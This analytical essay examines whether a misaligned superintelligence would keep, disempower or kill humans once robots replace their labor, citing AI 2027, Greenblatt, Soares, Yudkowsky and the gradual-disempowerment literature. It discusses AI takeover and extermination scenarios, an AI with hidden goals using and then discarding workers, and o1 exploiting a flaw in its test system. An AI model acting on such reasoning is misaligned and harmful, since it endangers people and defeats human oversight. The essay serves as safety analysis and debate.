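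At a power plant, more productive workers would mainly let the AI use fewer of them. A US reactor already produces over 90 per cent of its maximum output, so better advice to the staff could raise output only slightly. If each person did six times as much work (2 × 3), a plant with 600 workers could run with about 100.

### How quickly a robot pays for itself

People would keep this work until robots became the better buy. Davidson and Hadshar start with a worker paid $40,000 a year and assume that a robot's work would be worth six times as much:

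$40,000 × 6 = $240,000 a year.

A robot that cost $100,000 would then pay for itself in about five months. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets six weeks. He assumes a $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of labor that costs $30 an hour, which saves about $263,000 a year. The two estimates of the robot's yearly value are almost the same, so most of the difference comes from the purchase price.

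Both calculations hold only if the robot works at least as well as a person and hardly ever stops. A robot that worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed would do about $55,000 worth of work a year at Binder's wage. It would take 22 months to repay $100,000, and many of today's robots might wear out before then.

A robot would also pay for itself much faster than the number of robots could double. One buyer would recover the price of one robot in five months, while existing factories supplied everything else. To keep doubling the number of robots, an economy would eventually have to double its factories, machine tools and power plants too.

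Figures for US manufacturing give an idea of how long that takes. Davidson and Hadshar's paper gives them as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but the units must be trillions, because manufacturing adds well over $2 trillion a year to US output. If the smaller figure is a year's output and the larger is the value of the buildings and equipment, a sector that reinvested all its output could reproduce them in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1). Robots that worked through the night would shorten this by producing more with the same equipment.

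With their corrections, Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that the first doublings would take around a year, though their appendix ends with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They think the first doublings would be quick because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

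Binder reaches a similar answer by another method. He uses 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested all its output. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow growth. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

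Those rates apply once the economy is fully automated. In Binder's model, doubling total output from today's level takes several years, and doubling electricity generation takes about four. During the boom, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and he thinks more people might work in factories than before. An AI would therefore have the most use for human workers during this period, before the machines they were building could replace them.

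Building the robots might not take very many people. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 workers to build factories producing 10 million humanoids a year, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A single large carmaker employs more people than that, though the estimate leaves out everyone who makes the parts.

Binder's weakest assumption is that hardware does not hold robots back. He argues that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, so an AI that can do any job on a computer could do the same. This is persuasive for machines designed for one kind of task, but less so for general repair work, because today's humanoids often overheat and have weak hands.

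### Workers with cameras and earpieces

In their Asterisk debate, Cotra asked Lee about a milestone before full self-sufficiency. A thousand unskilled people would keep a population of AIs running. They would wear cameras on their heads and get instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society like this at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

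Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people an AI would need. Cotra imagined millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining odd jobs. Lee first guessed tens of millions of people, but later said he wasn't sure whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. His examples of jobs that would still need people include climbing telephone poles to replace cables and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect them.

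Suppose 20 million people sustain AI today, which fits the rough guess the two of them share. If machines took over 95 per cent of the work, a million people would remain, falling to 200,000 at 99 per cent and 2,000 at 99.99 per cent. Getting by with so few is harder because the sites are far apart. The United States alone has more than 12,000 power plants. If an AI kept a tenth of them and wanted one person on hand at each, day and night, it would need about 6,000 people, since each post would take five people to cover. Cotra's estimate of thousands therefore looks too low unless the AI shut down most existing infrastructure and concentrated on a few sites.

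The number of workers determines what kind of power over people the AI would need. To force twenty million people to work, or one person in 400 worldwide, an AI would need something like a state, with police, food supplies and transport, and it would have to expect sabotage. If it needed only eight thousand, or one person in a million, it could plausibly find them among people who admired it, wanted the money or didn't know whom they were working for. It could also hold that many at a few guarded sites.

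Earpieces would also weaken the workers' position. An experienced chip engineer who quits takes their knowledge with them, but if the AI has that knowledge, it can give the earpiece to someone else. AI Impacts argued that an AI could not easily force or persuade the many skilled people it would need around the world, but that argument is much weaker if most of them don't need to be skilled. Some skills would still be hard to replace, because a beginner told exactly how to weld a pipe would still lack a welder's steady hand.

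### Would people be too useful to discard?

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, has an ending in which an AI uses human workers and then dispenses with them. In 2028 a superintelligent AI with hidden goals manages new industrial zones in the United States, and China builds similar ones. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Through phones and augmented-reality glasses, the AI gives them detailed instructions for building factories generations ahead of human designs. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 people realise that they are obsolete outside a few niche trades, and most live on a generous basic income. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone because they are in the way of its expansion.

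No one has to force these workers, because they come for the money and their governments believe the AI is on their side. The AI needs them only for the first part of its plan. In the short summary of AI 2027, it turns on people once they have built "a sufficient number of robots".

The scenario's timetable is very fast. Companies shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about 5,300 a month. To reach a million a month by December 2028, output would have to double roughly every four months, compared with every six months in recent years. The scenario's robots include other kinds, and a superintelligence is converting car factories to make them, so this might be possible. But a million a month is more than Denain and Rivière think human engineers could plausibly reach even two years later.

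The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, thinks an AI would have no reason to discard people. Huge numbers of people already work long hours to build data centres, power supplies and chip factories, and countries compete to spend more on them. He suggests that if an AI had planned this, it would have made people believe the plan was their own idea. He adds that people are cheap, that mining rare earths is too messy for robots, and that an AI would prefer the cold vacuum of space to a wet planet.

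This is mostly right about the present. But whether people stay cheap depends on what robots cost, and Stock gives no reason why mining should always be too messy for a robot. He also describes how an AI that had tired of people might get rid of them. It would let them serve it for another century while they helped it build robots and train those robots to do every human job. Then it would switch itself off and let civilisation collapse. Stock finds it hard to imagine why an AI would want this. But in his story, as in AI 2027, the AI waits only until it has the robots. After that, people's usefulness would no longer protect them, and they would be relying on the AI having no motive to harm them.

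### What would set the length of the period

The first limit on replacing human workers is how fast robots can be built. Going from 60,000 robots to a billion takes about 14 doublings, or 14 years if the number doubles every year. Davidson and Hadshar expect production to speed up because manufacturers get better with practice. They estimate from the records of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and all 14 less than six years.

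The last of those doublings would take about three weeks each, which seems too short to build new factories. Denain and Rivière find that building a factory takes six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. If no doubling took less than six months, the 14 would take eight and a half years (3 + 11 × 0.5). An AI that wanted only enough robots to maintain itself could stop much sooner. Building ten million would take about five years on the same assumptions. These estimates start from the point when robots can do the work, which most of today's robots can't.

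Robots also need repairs, and until they can repair one another, a larger fleet needs more human technicians. If one person could maintain 50 robots (an invented figure), 10 million robots would need 200,000 technicians. The need for technicians may shrink as they work, because the cameras that let an AI direct their repairs also record how to do them. One AI lab already offers free repairs to collect such recordings, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*. The workers wear sensors, and the lab uses the video to train robots.

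People could remain necessary for the last few per cent of tasks long after machines did nearly everything else. Binder doesn't think this would slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. But even if growth continued, an AI might not be able to manage without people. If the one remaining task were replacing failed transformers, the AI would lose its power supply without people to do it.

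Workers who refused to wear the earpieces would give the AI a stronger reason to build robots quickly, but workers who refused to build the robots could prolong its dependence on humans. Binder doubts that governments could sustain such a refusal for long, since an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would soon be much richer than its neighbours. People would also have to see a reason to refuse, and in AI 2027 the workers see a well-paid job and an AI that has done nothing wrong so far.

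## If humans were not the efficient choice, would they be removed or killed?

Human inefficiency alone isn't enough to conclude that a superintelligence would kill people. If Spain automates its shunt reactors, as the panel on the 2025 blackout recommended, the operators who switch them by hand will lose one of their tasks, but they may well keep their jobs, and the change won't kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the conclusion requires more than inefficiency. Their two central points in *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online material for their book, are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. An AI that did care would have a reason to keep people alive after they stopped being useful.

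### The missing premises

Getting from "inefficient" to "extinct" takes at least four steps, and each has premises of its own:

1. *From inefficient to out of work.* A suitable machine has to exist and be worth the cost of switching, and whoever controls the plant has to choose it.
2. *From out of work to powerless.* People without jobs can still own land, vote and command armies. They would have to lose that power too, either suddenly or gradually.
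3. *From powerless to dead.* The AI has to gain something by killing people or by taking what they need to live, and no other motive, owner or law can be strong enough to stop it.
4. *From many deaths to extinction.* Whatever kills most people also has to reach the rest, and the survivors have to be unable to recover.

Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure of each of the last three steps, given the ones before it. The chance of all three is then 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, so extinction is only about as likely as not, even with fairly high confidence in every step.

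Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole path. They distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but never regain influence over the future. Because people live all over the world in very different conditions, anyone arguing that humans would go extinct has to explain why none of them could adapt.

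An AI could also skip a step. It might kill people in order to seize power, while their work was still useful to it.

### Operators as a threat

People who keep a power system running can also stop it. In the winter of 1973–74, British coal miners refused to work overtime, and the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. It called an election that February and lost office.

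Workers at an AI's power plants could strike, damage equipment, cut off its electricity or help build a rival AI. But the AI could deal with most of these threats by taking away the workers' access, for example by locking former operators out of the control room so they can't switch anything off.

The usual reason given for why a superintelligence would kill humans, rather than just replace them, is that they might build a rival AI. In the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real problem for the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads, gives the same reason.

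A commenter on Soares's post replied that several superintelligent AI police officers for each person would use little energy compared with the person's body. That looks wrong for today's chips. By the estimates given earlier, matching one human brain would take 7 to 700 kilowatts, while a body runs on about 120 watts. The claim could be right for an AI with far more efficient computers.

People therefore threaten the AI most when it is weak, but a weak AI probably still needs some of them to keep its power on. A very powerful AI could manage without people and would also have the resources to guard them. The most dangerous time for people may be in between, when the AI has enough robots to do without them but isn't yet sure of staying in control.

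### Land, sunlight and heat

People who posed no threat could still be in the way, because they need farmland, water, sunlight and a tolerable climate, most of which an AI could use for something else. Soares points out that an indifferent AI could take Earth's resources as well as the much larger ones in space, as long as taking Earth's gained more energy than it used.

An AI could also kill people through pollution and heat without wanting anything they had. MIRI suggests that rapidly multiplying machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. A rough calculation shows how fast the machinery would have to grow. People use about 19 terawatts of energy, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Extra heat equal to 40 per cent of that sunlight would warm the surface by about

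288 × (1.4^0.25 − 1) ≈ 25°C,

even without any feedback from the climate, and most of the planet would then be too hot to live in. Producing that much heat would take about 2,500 times today's energy use, or just over eleven doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate that Binder expects once the economy is fully automated, this would take eleven years. To do it in six months, the AI would have to double its energy use every 16 days. Ordinary factories and robots could hardly grow that fast, so MIRI's figure depends on something like the tiny self-replicating machines that Cotra expects. The calculation also assumes that the energy comes from fuel or from space, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed Earth anyway.

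### What it would cost to spare people

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. By his estimate, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

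The share is tiny because the total is very large. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another LessWrong post, says a civilisation from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, so a billionth would be about four.

An AI that spent so few resources on people might not preserve much of their lives. Greenblatt says that an AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. Preserving Earth's environment would take more than a shelter, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

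Yudkowsky replies that an AI has no reason to do something just because it would take few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap to light Earth would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which Yudkowsky says Arnault wouldn't give to a stranger who asked.

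Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, draws the opposite conclusion in the comments under Soares's post. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he argues that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in.

Both points fit into one rule. Let *w* be the value that the AI places on people's survival, as a share of the value of everything else it could do, and let *c* be the cost of sparing them, measured in the same way. The AI spares people if

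w > c.

If *c* is a billionth, almost any concern for people is enough for the AI to keep them alive, but an AI with no concern (*w* = 0) would let them die however small *c* is. A small *c* makes the exact degree of concern less important, but it is not evidence that the AI has any concern.

An impatient AI would lose more by waiting. If it valued future gains 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce their value by about 0.01 ÷ 12, or 0.08 per cent, which is nearly a million times more than a billionth. It would spare people only if it cared about them at least that much. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over in the first place, and more reason to make deals with people.

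### How Greenblatt reaches one half

Greenblatt's estimates all assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, and they exclude cases where the AIs got it through deals with people that they mostly keep. He guesses that about half of the people alive would then die, averaged across the possible outcomes, and he puts the chance of extinction at around 25 per cent. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years, and he counts as dead anyone an AI changes into a very different person without their consent.

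Industrial expansion is the largest of his three causes of death. He thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 20 per cent likely that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to acting on something it cares about so little. The chance that people survive the expansion because of a small motive is therefore

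0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70 per cent.

He then makes this a little more optimistic, because the AI might care about people a good deal (he gives this a 30 per cent chance) or might not want to expand quickly.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts and securing power afterwards | about 25% of people in expectation, if the expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
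| An AI that wants to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

If the three risks of extinction are independent, together they come to 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 22 per cent, close to the 25 per cent he gives. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the total is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that an AI would care even a little. A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions couldn't put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent. If the same formula uses 15 per cent instead, the chance that a small motive saves people from the expansion falls from 68 to 12 per cent.

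Greenblatt gives two reasons for his high figure. The AI might have some concern for people itself, or others (such as aliens it meets later) might pay it to keep people alive. This is his most important number but has the least support, because he says he ran out of time to discuss these reasons in detail.

His guesses have also changed. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. That makes the chance of extinction after a takeover about 33 per cent. He later edited the comment to lower the 50 per cent estimate to about 20 per cent.

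### Would an AI care even a little?

Soares's post is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Christiano objected that this leaves out the most important question. He thought billions of deaths were about 50 per cent likely after a takeover, and wrote that the post did a bad job of explaining why the figure wasn't 1 per cent. He argued that preferences form messily and that people would be prominent in an AI's history because they built it. He couldn't think of a plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident an AI wouldn't care about people even a little, for good or ill.

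Soares conceded that he hadn't thought much about the question and that he considered it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans". But he expected it to build an improved imitation of people, which he counts as killing them. He also allowed that people might end up in an alien zoo.

Another commenter said that most readers care much more about whether their families will die than about who gets the distant galaxies, so warnings of near-certain death have to be accurate. Soares denied misleading anyone, but he edited the post to make clear that it assumed an indifferent AI.

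Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point about imitations in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. Suppose an AI picks up millions of preferences from its training data, including one for free people to get what they want. Its other preferences would probably distort that one. People who want to conserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to conserve people might similarly alter them. It might also count nearly every creature as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, or give each human whatever they wish for until someone wishes for humanity's destruction.

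This is a good reason not to expect a pleasant future from an AI that cares a little about people, but a weaker reason to expect death, because several of their examples leave people alive. One is a small habitable world where people's cruel wishes are granted as well as their kind ones. Another is a government that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

They still think extinction is much more likely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that an AI would most likely consume Earth for its resources, though they don't mean their book's title as a claim of complete certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively soon. That figure can't be compared directly with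 Greenblatt's 25 per cent, which assumes that a takeover has already happened.

Lawfare's review calls the book's central claim unproven. The claim depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI, none of which is about how well people run power plants.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that people will survive with very little power. The post compares AIs to humans who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Those humans wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them was safe and took few resources. Training on human writing might give AIs that much goodwill towards people.

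The post also argues that an advanced AI would have less reason to treat people badly if they were useless to it. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people get something out of them, whereas an advanced AI would have no use for people. This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would keep people as livestock, but it would not apply while the AI still needed workers.

A commenter on the post thought this balance was fragile, because people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less and would have a real share of power if AIs valued them slightly more.

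### Few deaths or extinction

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between, mainly because people would fight back. If they saw that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans, they would resist desperately, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For the industry to kill billions by accident and spare the rest, the AI would also have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to mind billions of deaths afterwards.

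Levin also expects human defences to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. He adds that most airliner accidents kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

The argument about fighting back is strongest if the takeover is slow or incomplete. Greenblatt describes AIs that already hold effectively all power, and resistance might not threaten them enough to provoke an extermination. The comparison with air crashes is even weaker, because everyone on a plane is in the same crash, while people on Earth are spread across thousands of miles.

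Levin gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo. He gives 8 per cent to a superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to it killing fewer than 1 per cent. These figures don't assume a takeover. If there is one, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. One can get this number by counting only the first two groups as takeovers and supposing that half of people die in the middle one:

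(29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89.

If he reached his estimate that way, it leaves out takeovers in which almost nobody dies, so nearly all of his "few deaths" cases would be ones in which no AI takes over.

He also questions whether a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses at all. When today's AIs defy people, he writes, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. Such an AI might kill everyone even if doing so caused it great harm. This possibility weakens every argument based on how few resources it would take to spare people, but it weakens the efficiency argument just as much, since an irrational AI might also run its power plants badly.

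### If the AI only mildly prefers efficiency

A strict optimiser always picks the highest-scoring plan, however small the gain, while a mild one accepts any plan that is good enough. The difference matters for land and climate as well as jobs, because an AI satisfied with a few gigawatts would not cover Earth with solar panels.

The difference matters less for the threat that people pose to the AI, since an AI that wanted only one power station would still lose everything if someone switched the AI off. But it might be content with a 99 per cent chance of keeping the station, whereas a strict optimiser would kill people to raise its chance from 99.9 per cent to 99.99.

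Settling for a good enough plan wouldn't give an AI a reason to spare anyone, though. An AI that accepts any plan within 1 per cent of the best would accept both a plan that kills everyone and one that spares them, because their value differs by only a billionth. A habit from its training, an instruction from its owner or a law could determine which it chose. A strict optimiser could also spare people, if it valued them more than what it would gain by killing them. So an AI's concern for people matters more than how strictly it optimises.

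Yudkowsky doubts that AIs would stay mild. He argues that companies would replace an easygoing AI with one that earns more by solving harder problems. He gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which had to break into a program during a security test. The program failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, and that an AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that it could always pursue a little further.

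The argument about companies is persuasive, since one AI with unlimited goals could do the damage even if all the others had limited ones. But o1's behaviour is poor evidence for unlimited goals, because the task it pursued so persistently had a definite end. A company might want an AI that never gives up on a repair without wanting one that covers the planet in power stations.

### If several AIs compete

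An AI could lose much more by sparing people if it has rivals. A single AI in control of everything would lose almost nothing from a month's delay. But suppose two equally matched AIs each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people and the other doesn't, it ends up with half its rival's industry and may lose a war. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Even AIs that all cared a little about people might destroy Earth's climate because none could risk slowing down first.

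They could avoid this by agreeing to slow down, but the agreement might not include people. One commenter under Soares's post said that AIs could agree to split the universe between them and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. Another compared them to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another and still conquered everyone else. A third replied that AIs could trade with people too, and that nobody had shown why AIs would cooperate more easily with each other than with people.

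People would probably do best if the AIs were about equally strong and still needed human help, because each AI would then have a reason to bid for that help. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the first human-level AIs might fear that a superintelligence would not share their values either, and might push for a pause in building one. A reader thought this unlikely, because nothing suggests that AIs would be attached to their current values the way many people are.

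### If people keep legal control

If no AI seized anything and companies and governments simply replaced people wherever machines were better, people would still own the power plants and could vote to change how they were run. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing that AI agents act through special corporations, answers the worry that these corporations would grow too powerful by arguing that people would still elect governments, regulate AI and redistribute its wealth. Taxing AIs might even discourage work less than taxing people does, because AIs may have no sense of leisure.

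*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these rights would become less effective. People influence the economy and the state by voting, buying and protesting, but also because both depend on their work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, which gives even dictators a reason to keep enough of them healthy and loyal. Police officers can refuse orders, and workers can strike. If AIs did all of this work, governments and companies would lose much less by ignoring people.

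Competition would push companies and countries to replace people. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that kept human soldiers might fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy, and because companies stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction without any AI deciding to kill anyone.

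Redistribution may not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Governments depend on the citizens they tax, and that dependence is reversed when citizens live on government payments. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares this to countries that live on oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend oil money on jobs and services for citizens who have little say in politics. The Gulf states are a better example of relative disempowerment, and they show that a government can look after people it doesn't tax. But their rulers are human and still need local soldiers and officials, whereas a fully automated state would need neither.

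Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that would slow this down. People organise, protest and change their minds about new technology. They also react to what they expect. Depositors who believe a healthy bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could cause serious conflict long before any loss of control.

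Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics. Jedlička is probably right that people won't give up their influence quietly, but people would probably have less and less to bargain with, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. A strike at a power station works only while the station can't run without the strikers, so people could resist most effectively before robots replaced them.
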